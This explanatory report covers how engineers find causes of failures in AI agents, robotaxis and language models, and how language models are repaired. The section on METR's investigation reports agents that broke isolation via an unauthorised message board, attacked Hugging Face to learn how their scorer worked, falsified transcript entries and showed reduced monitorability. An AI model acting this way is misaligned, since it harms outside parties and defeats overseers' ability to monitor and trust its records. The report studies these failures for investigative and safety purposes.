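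OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. However, Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decline on the company's standard monitorability tests as well. OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. If those flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less, rather than because it behaved better.

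Debugging requires more than monitorability, because a monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, while an engineer also needs to find the cause. The written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses, which engineers can test by changing the suspected input and rerunning the step, or by examining the model's internal activity.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, investigators had to explain a failure that involved far more text than any benchmark. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

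METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders studied the incident. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, many millions of tokens long.

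These records were much more complete than the first ones. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the final set, OpenAI simply searched for agents that had interacted with the board. To check the set's completeness, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for their origin in the transcripts. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable sender of another six. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In a test on actions with known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

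Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and classify them. This took about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. To study the agents' motives, METR selected 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model labelled every reason it found in their transcripts, and an agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
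|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. But METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and it considers the two main reasons hard to separate.

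METR also reported weaknesses in its method. The AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, the classifier returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

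Some of the transcripts were also unreliable, because agents had learned to make the record show a different command from the one that ran. METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These were small, obvious tests, but more skilful tampering would be harder to detect. METR found no agents trying to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer, and many wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, which makes the reasoning more credible as evidence. The reasoning could still omit causes, as it did in the hint experiment.

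In the clearest finding, as with the misread date, agents acted on a false belief. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents given these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours, some had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but after reading the paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it anyway, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

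This early mistake is a plausible root cause, but so are the impossible tasks and the shared software that let isolated agents exchange messages. Testing these explanations would require running the agents again with one condition changed. METR had an unusually detailed record of the failure but could not rerun the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of them and no longer let even its own researchers use it.

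METR could also learn little from the transcripts about why the models were inclined to behave this way. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they followed requests on the board, but the agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove its cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI's own report dates the behaviour to May, but nearly all the transcripts METR studied begin on or after 7 July.

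## Finding the cause of a self-driving failure

METR could read the transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face but could not run the agents again. Engineers who investigate a robotaxi crash usually have more to work with, because the car has recorded what its sensors received and much of what its software computed, and the company still has the software.

### Replaying a recorded drive

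A robotaxi's log contains camera images, radar and lidar readings, the time each arrived, and the messages the software's modules sent one another. To replay a drive, engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software on a computer in the office. If they also preserve the timing, the software should compute nearly the same objects, predictions and planned paths as it did on the road.

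Engineers can then check the modules one at a time to find the fault. Suppose a car did not brake for a cyclist. The engineers first run the perception module alone on the recorded images and find that the cyclist is missing from its list of objects. They add the cyclist by hand, pass the corrected list to the prediction and planning modules, and check whether the planned path now includes braking. If it does, the perception error caused this failure; if not, a later module also has a fault. Zeller tested the size of the list in his sorting program in the same way.

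The method depends on the interfaces between modules. A person can compare an entry such as "cyclist, 20 metres ahead, moving left at 4 metres per second" with the video. The comparison shows which module went wrong, but not why a neural network inside it missed the cyclist.

### When the car leaves the recording

A simple replay is valid only as long as the car does what it did in the recording. Suppose the recorded car kept a steady speed, and the repaired software brakes at 5 metres per second squared. After one second the car should be 2.5 metres behind its recorded position, and after two seconds 10 metres behind. But the images still show the street from the recorded position, so the cyclist appears to get closer as if the car had never braked. Other road users don't respond to the change either. A driver who swerved around the robotaxi in the recording still swerves, even if the robotaxi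 would no longer be there.

Closed-loop simulation deals with this by feeding the software's decisions back into the scene. At each step, which might last a tenth of a second, the simulator moves the car according to the software's steering and braking commands, calculates what the sensors would receive from the new position, and sends that data to the software.

The simulator has to generate whatever the log does not contain. Some simulators skip the sensors and give the planner a list of objects, which is enough for studying a planning fault but cannot reproduce a perception error. Others generate new camera images, but flaws in those images may cause the network to fail. Engineers must also decide how other road users react. If they replay the recorded movements, a following car may drive through a robotaxi that has braked in the simulation. They can use a model of human behaviour instead,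 but the result then depends on that model.

Once the scene is adjustable, engineers can search for variants that cause the failure. They might change the cyclist's speed, angle and starting time, the robotaxi's speed and the position of a parked van. Ten values for each of these five properties give 100,000 combinations, so engineers usually use a search program that scores each run and tries more variants close to the worst ones. The score might be, for instance, the smallest gap between the car and the cyclist. If two variants are nearly identical but only one ends in a crash, they differ in the small way that Zeller looks for. Simulation also makes it practical to approach the same junction 299 times.

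### The collision in Santa Monica

Engineers can use the same technique to ask what a different driver would have done. Waymo did so after one of its robotaxis hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates such crashes, gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The robotaxi, approaching from the opposite direction at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

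In Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company put the impact speed at under 6 mph. It said that its peer-reviewed model showed a fully attentive human driver hitting her at about 14 mph. The statement gave no reaction time, braking strength or distance, but a standard formula shows roughly what the claim involves:

```
impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance
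```

If both drivers start at 17 mph and brake equally hard, the human brakes over only 37% of the distance that the robotaxi had, because, with speeds in mph, 17² − 14² is 93 and 17² − 6² is 253. For hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the difference is about 2 metres, which a car at 17 mph covers in just over a quarter of a second, a believable delay for a person.

The impact speed depends heavily on the starting speed. By the same formula, a driver who approached at 10 mph and had only the human's short braking distance would have hit the girl at under 3 mph. In practice, that driver would have covered less ground before reacting, leaving more room to brake, and might not have hit her at all. Waymo's comparison can therefore be correct without showing that the robotaxi drove carefully enough beforehand.

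The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The *ODI Resume* mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph one.

Waymo's older model, NIEON, mainly models when an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict would react. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, ReD, developed with TU Delft. ReD also simulates how a careful driver anticipates a hazard and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo released research code for it under a non-commercial licence, so outsiders can test its assumptions. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), a press report from that month, confirms that the 14 mph figure came from the older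 model and that both federal investigations were still open. A ReD simulation of the approach to the school would be more relevant to NHTSA's question, but the announcement doesn't include one.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. Uber played back the sensor data at the investigators' request, and the investigators used it to reconstruct almost step by step how the system had perceived the woman. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence.

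| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
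| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The car detected her in good time, but it never labelled her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across its lane. Two rules turned the changing labels into a wrong prediction. Whenever a label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted, the software expected anything labelled as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane. The software discarded the sensors' record of her sideways movement, which would have been about 6 metres between the first detection and the last row of the table at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second.

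The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the supervisor to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake at its permitted maximum only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The supervisor had been looking down and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph.

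A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how Uber's braking rules affected the crash. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car would have needed nearly 27 metres to stop. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in just under 21 metres. If the brakes took a fifth of a second to respond, full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph.

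Volvo ran a fuller counterfactual with the emergency braking system it had built into the SUV. Uber's self-driving system switched off Volvo's braking system whenever it was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. With its braking system on, the SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

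The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the supervisor's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its supervisors among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

For an engineer, the more useful causes are in the design. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake at the permitted maximum even when a collision was unavoidable. Someone could read each of the old rules, see what it had done in this case and write a better one. The investigators did not need to examine the inside of a neural network. The recorded labels don't explain why the perception system kept changing the object's label, so the explanation is most complete for the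 parts of the software that people wrote.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward about 6 metres with her trapped underneath.

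Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis, with many passages blacked out, in a filing to a California regulator. Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise examining the log frame by frame in Webviz, a program that displays what each module computed. They also reviewed Cruise's root-cause analysis and interviewed its staff. The engineers found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

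When the car hit the woman, its collision detector used the object's most recent tracked position to determine where the impact had occurred. The lidar detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the tracking was inaccurate, so the detector registered a collision with the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side collision.

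The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this instruction should have kept it where it was. But its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software looked for another spot. The car started moving again less than a tenth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one wheel had turned too far relative to the others, which the software misidentified as a mechanical problem.

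Exponent names the mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Both seem to be causes in the debugging sense, because correcting either one should have kept the car still. The intermittent labelling of the woman did not matter at this stage. A correct label would have led to the same manoeuvre, because the software responded to every object other than a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian.

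Whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place is less clear. The analysis puts the last moment for braking at 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane. The car sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent compared this with a human driver by adding typical reaction and braking times:

| Event a driver could react to | Time before impact | Assumed reaction time | Reaction plus braking |
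|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan hits the woman | 2.9 s | 2.0–3.0 s | 3.1–4.2 s |
| She separates from the Nissan | 1.17 s | 2.0–3.0 s | 3.1–4.2 s |
| She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 0.78 s | 1.1–1.6 s | 2.2–2.8 s |

In every row a human needs more time than is available, but the gap in the first row is small. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too, using reaction times for an unexpected hazard at night. A driver already watching the woman, stranded in the next lane with a car heading for her, might react as quickly as people do to an expected hazard. The total would then be 2.2 to 2.8 seconds, and the driver could have stopped.

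Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the same material to criticise the car's behaviour before the emergency. The car accelerated by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It later tracked her and the Nissan on paths that could meet, but did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the car soon lost track of her, and Koopman says it behaved as though it had forgotten her. He correctly points out that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the impact, but this assumes that the software could recognise her instantly. His stronger point is that the car had several seconds' warning of a dangerous situation and did not slow down.

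Exponent agrees that the car's failure to anticipate the pedestrian entering its lane contributed to the collision. Its finding of no software fault therefore means only that the components worked as designed, and here the design was inadequate. Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles (NHTSA, 2023). The repair described in the notice changes what the cars do after a crash, which would not by itself make them anticipate one.

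### A bus in two sections, and braking for no reason

Just over six months earlier, on 23 March 2023, another Cruise car had driven into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise traced this to the way its software predicted the movement of vehicles that bend in the middle. According to an InsideEVs account of the recall, the rear section of the bus hid the front section from the car, and when the bus slowed, the software relied on its prediction that the front section was still moving forward and braked too late. The recall covered 300 vehicles, and NHTSA recorded that Cruise had repaired them all by 25 March, two days after the crash.

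Missy Cummings, an engineer who had recently advised NHTSA, gave a different explanation later that year in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that the model estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that had located it correctly. In both accounts, an expectation about the bus overrode evidence from the sensors, but the two explanations would lead to different repairs. An outsider cannot tell which is correct without the log.

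Manufacturers have explained some cases of phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. In October 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update to its driver-assistance software caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. It traced the problem to a break in communication between two chips, which disrupted the networks that process camera images. Cummings later reported that NHTSA had received 758 complaints about phantom braking from owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y by May 2022. She called its cause "still a mystery", which was too sweeping given the cases already explained.

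Phantom braking probably has more than one cause. A shadow, a false radar echo, a wrong map and a mistaken prediction can all make a car brake, and the driver feels the same jolt each time. Even a very accurate system will sometimes brake for nothing. If a car makes ten separate judgements per second about whether to brake, and one in a million is a false alarm, this will happen about once every 28 hours of driving. Engineers can require more evidence before braking, but then the car will react later to real hazards, as Uber's did in Tempe. Owners' complaints also rarely include the sensor data and internal messages from the moment the car braked, which engineers would need to tell one cause from another.

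### Automating the search for a cause

Exponent needed days of expert work to analyse one crash. Simulators produce thousands of crashes, so researchers have built tools that automate part of the analysis.

ACAV, which Huijia Sun and colleagues published in 2024, analyses the recording of a crash. It uses the messages between modules to discard the parts unrelated to the crash. It then checks the rest against safety rules, such as keeping a minimum distance, and works backwards to the events that led to the violation. The researchers tested it on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It reported a causal event in 93.64% of 110 simulated crashes. To test whether its answers were correct, they inserted known faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. ACAV correctly identified causal events in 96.44% of the crashes due to prediction errors and 85.73% of those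 due to planning errors.

ROCAS, also from 2024, runs experiments rather than only reading the record. It changes the simulated scene to find the road user who triggered the crash, compares runs to find the responsible module, and then changes that module's settings until the crash no longer happens. This is closer to Zeller's proof of a cause, because ROCAS tests its answer by rerunning the crash. It has been demonstrated on 12 categories of crash. It looks for wrong settings, so it would not find a gap in a network's training data.

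These hit rates come from simulated crashes, and in ACAV's stricter test, the researchers chose the faults. Real crashes may have several causes, as the ones in Tempe and San Francisco did. Both tools also need a system with separate modules whose messages they can read or whose settings they can change.

### Driving networks without modules

An end-to-end driving network has no such messages, and none of its layers has to contain an entry for a pedestrian. If Uber's car had worked this way, the log would have contained the camera images, the path and the impact, but no table of changing labels. In the 2016 MIT Technology Review article *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, Karl Iagnemma of the robotaxi start-up nuTonomy called the output of such a network "a fairly inscrutable function".

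When a single network drives the car, engineers can still replay the drive and alter the input, for example by erasing a cyclist from the images to see whether the car's path changes. Pomerleau discovered his network's dependence on roadside grass in much the same way. But engineers cannot correct one module's output and pass it to the next, as they could in a modular system. If the car does not brake, the replay alone does not show whether the network failed to detect the cyclist, predicted that the cyclist would stop, or gave too little weight to the danger.

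A failure in a modular car can also be hard to explain, because a module may be a deep network, as Cruise's prediction module was. Exponent could identify what that module had predicted about the woman in the crosswalk, but the published analysis does not give a reason for that prediction. Clear interfaces narrow the search to one module, but if that module is a trained network, engineers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

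Companies have offered different substitutes for the lost interfaces. Tesla uses an end-to-end network for its driver-assistance software. In October 2025, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the same network can produce outputs that people can read, including a three-dimensional map of occupied space, a list of objects and descriptions in ordinary language. In December 2025, Waymo argued against relying on a purely end-to-end design. Its large driving model can be trained end to end but still represents objects and roads explicitly, and a separate layer checks the proposed path. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, also from late 2025, outputs a planned path with a short explanation, such as that the car is slowing down because a cyclist is ahead.

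Outputs such as a list of detected objects help with debugging only if the car's planned path depends on them. A network could calculate the list and the path separately from the same images. The list might then correctly include a pedestrian whom the path does not avoid, and an engineer who trusted the list would wrongly rule out a perception error. An engineer can check for this by deleting a pedestrian from the list and seeing whether the car still brakes. This test is possible only where a later part of the software reads the list, because otherwise changing the list has no effect on the path.

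Nvidia reported that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between its Alpamayo model's written reasoning and the car's actions by 37%. The two are consistent if, for example, the car slows down when the text describes slowing down. This doesn't show that the text made the car slow down, since the model could have produced both from the images.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested this dependence directly in smaller systems. The researchers trained models to write their reasoning and then plan a path, and removed different kinds of information. Planning scores fell sharply without the data about the car's own motion and route, but changed only slightly without the reasoning. The paper suggests that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training. These were research models, so the result does not show that Alpamayo's explanations are also by-products, but it shows that a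 fluent and plausible explanation can have little influence on the path. Yanda Chen's experiment with hints found a similar weakness in the written reasoning of chatbots.

### Who holds the recordings

All of these methods require the log, which belongs to the company whose car crashed. The company also has the software needed to replay it and the engineers who understand its format. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB relied on Uber for the data and the playback, though it could compare some of the data with recordings from Volvo's control units. Exponent said it could not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of what Cruise supplied.

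By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in the same filing by Cruise. The company's representatives met regulators that day and did not mention the dragging. They had planned to play a 45-second video of it without comment, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, so it was not a disinterested investigator either. The legal scholar Smith (2024) observed that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention those at General Motors.

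American authorities can compel companies to provide some of this information. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo's report on the Santa Monica collision led to the investigation there. NHTSA can then demand further records and press for a recall. NTSB can subpoena evidence but can only recommend changes. The public sees much less than these agencies do. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's report on Santa Monica, has the day and street names blanked out and contains only a short summary of events in the company's words. An outside engineer could not use it to replay the crash or check the claim that an attentive driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph.

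## Repairing a language model

After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could repair their software by rewriting rules they could read, such as the one that delayed braking for a second. Developers can seldom repair a language model by rewriting a line of code, so they choose among several less direct repairs, which change different parts of the system and can break different things.

### Five ways to change an answer

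Suppose a chatbot keeps giving the wrong date for a treaty.

| Repair | What it changes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | The text that the model reads before each conversation | Other answers that the instruction happens to influence |
| Filter on outputs | Which answers reach the user | Good answers that resemble bad ones |
| Rollback | All the weights, back to an older version | Everything that has improved since then |
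| Further training on corrected examples | Potentially every weight | Behaviour that the training examples do not cover |
| Model editing | A few selected weights, often in one layer | Other facts that depend on the same weights |

Developers can write or remove an instruction, such as OpenAI's against mentioning goblins, in minutes. But the instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the unwanted behavior can return wherever the model runs without it.

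A filter also leaves the weights unchanged, but when harmful answers are rare, it can block more good answers than harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of the good ones. It stops 950 harmful answers and 9,990 good ones, or more than ten good answers for each harmful one. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *IRepair* that repairs that act while the model is running often treat symptoms instead of root causes and can slow the system down.

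Rolling back to an earlier version is the most predictable repair, because developers already know how that version behaves. It worked for GPT-4o's flattery because an update had introduced it. Rollback would not fix a wrong date that the model learned in its original training, because the earlier version would have the same error.

Further training can remove a fault from the weights, but Sculley's warning that "changing anything changes everything" applies. Imtiaz and colleagues found by trial and error that larger training steps tended to repair more of the fault but also do more damage elsewhere.

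### Editing a single fact

Model editing is the closest equivalent to correcting one line of code. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME). They first used a form of activation patching to find where a model retrieves a fact. They scrambled the name of the subject, such as the Space Needle, and then restored the original activity at one layer and token at a time.

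In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, scrambling the name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activity of a single middle layer at the name's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came through the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately.

The last step of that module multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, W. Meng and colleagues treat the multiplication as a lookup. The key is the list that enters W when the model has just read the subject's name, and the value is the list that comes out, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME takes three steps:

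1. It computes the key, *k*. The program runs the name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the activity, so that the key reflects the name and not one particular sentence.
2. It searches for a new value, *v*. This is an output of the module that makes "Paris" probable as the Space Needle's location but hardly changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that *k* now produces *v*:

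```
new W = W + (v − W·k) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ · k)
```

The difference *v* − W·*k* is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The table C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which patterns are common among keys, and its inverse reduces the change along patterns that many subjects share. The update is called "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

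This form explains why the edit mainly affects one association. If we leave out C for simplicity, any other key *q* receives the same change multiplied by its overlap with *k*:

```
change for q = (v − W·k) × (k·q) ÷ (k·k)
```

The Space Needle's own key has an overlap of 1, so it gets the whole change, and a key with an overlap of 0 gets none.

Most keys partly overlap the edited one. Let the value (1, 0) stand for Seattle and (0, 1) for Paris, so that the edit adds (−1, 1) to the Space Needle's value. If the key for Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, has an overlap of 0.2 with the Space Needle's key, the market's value moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2). The model still places the market in Seattle, so a test after this edit would find nothing wrong. If engineers then move two more Seattle landmarks to Paris, and their keys also overlap the market's by 0.2 but don't overlap each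 other or the Space Needle's, the market's value becomes (0.4, 0.6). The model now places the market in Paris, although nobody edited it.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts, each inserted separately into GPT-2 XL. They used false facts because the model could not have learned them already. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column gives the share in which it still gave the right answer the higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

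| Method | Edited statement | Same statement reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on how far weights move | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary training inserted the new fact but also changed the model's answers about similar subjects. Limiting the training reduced this spread, but the model then gave the new answer less often when the statement was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems. However, its 96.4% score on rewordings overstates how firmly the new fact holds, because the test only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. An answer with a probability of 2% passes if the old one has 1%. The new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited statement, but by only 62.7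 points on rewordings, which are closer to what users type.

An edit can also leave related facts inconsistent. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An engineer who corrected a treaty's date would probably need further edits for questions that start from the year or from the ruler who signed it. The model also doesn't reliably infer the consequences of an edit. After an edit stating that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

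Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store knowledge, not as a practical repair tool. Researchers have since used it to edit other material, but often in old models. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL and a smaller one on Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. Results like these are weak evidence of how well editing would work in a current chatbot.

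### Retraining the layers that matter most

A compromise is to retrain only part of the model. Imtiaz and colleagues took the idea from fault localisation in ordinary software. Their method, IRepair, needs pairs of bad and good answers to the same prompts. In each round of training, it does the following:

1. It takes a few bad answers and computes the gradient, which shows how strongly each weight affects their probability.
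2. It combines the gradients within each layer into a single number (the square root of the sum of their squares) and picks the layer with the highest number.
3. It trains only that layer on the matching good answers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. An optional penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

The program chooses again in every round, because once it has improved one layer, another may contribute more to the remaining bad answers.

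Imtiaz and colleagues used 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless texts to make three small models less toxic. They compared IRepair with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the whole model to prefer the better answer in each pair. On the smallest model, with 812 million weights, average toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 41.5 to 15.0 with DPO and to 7.7 with IRepair. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, rose from 19.4 to 24.1 with DPO but only to 20.9 with IRepair. Adding the penalty cut toxicity further, to 5.1, but raised perplexity to 22.4. Across all three models, they report that IRepair was 43.6% more effective than DPO and caused 46% less disruption.

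The experiment supports targeted retraining for a broad behavior like toxicity. It is weaker evidence that the method finds the source of an error, because a large gradient shows where a change would have the most effect, which may not be where the error arose. The models had at most 1.6 billion weights and had not been trained as chatbots. Perplexity is also a poor way to detect regressions, because it averages over a whole collection of text and would hardly change if the model could no longer give the date of one treaty.

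### Counting the answers that a repair breaks

To find regressions, developers have to compare the old and new versions prompt by prompt. If accuracy on the same 1,000 prompts rises from 90% to 92%, the new version may still fail on some prompts that the old one answered correctly.

| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 50 | 100 |
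| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The repair fixed 50 answers and broke 30, so one in 30 of the answers that used to be right is now wrong. The rise in accuracy gives only the difference between the two:

```
change in accuracy = (answers fixed − answers broken) ÷ all answers
```

A repair that fixed 20 answers and broke none would produce the same two-point rise, and so would one that fixed 100 and broke 80. The second would be much worse for a company that relies on some of the broken answers. It also matters which answers broke. Thirty broken answers scattered over many subjects may be tolerable, but 30 in a set of 40 questions about drug doses would be a reason not to release the update.

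The same counts help developers tell a real improvement from luck. If the repair had no overall effect, about half of the 80 changed answers would be fixed and half broken, and the two counts would typically differ by about 9 (the square root of 80) through chance. The actual difference is 20, so the improvement is probably real. But some answers change between runs even without a repair. Developers can measure this by running the old version twice. If 12 answers are right in the first run and wrong in the second, the repair probably caused only about 18 of the 30 regressions.

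### Ten faults repaired by trial and error

Some of the best evidence that repairs can work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which assigned the repairs to AI agents. An earlier agent from the same Anthropic fellowship programme, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), had already reduced a few faults in language models, including sycophancy and political bias. Chen and colleagues studied ten faults, each in an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. These included sycophancy, deception, claims that a source does not support, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

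For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agent then used the scores to plan its next attempt. A monitor rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.

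Three to five tests measured each fault. For each test, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the repair covered:

```
gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)
```

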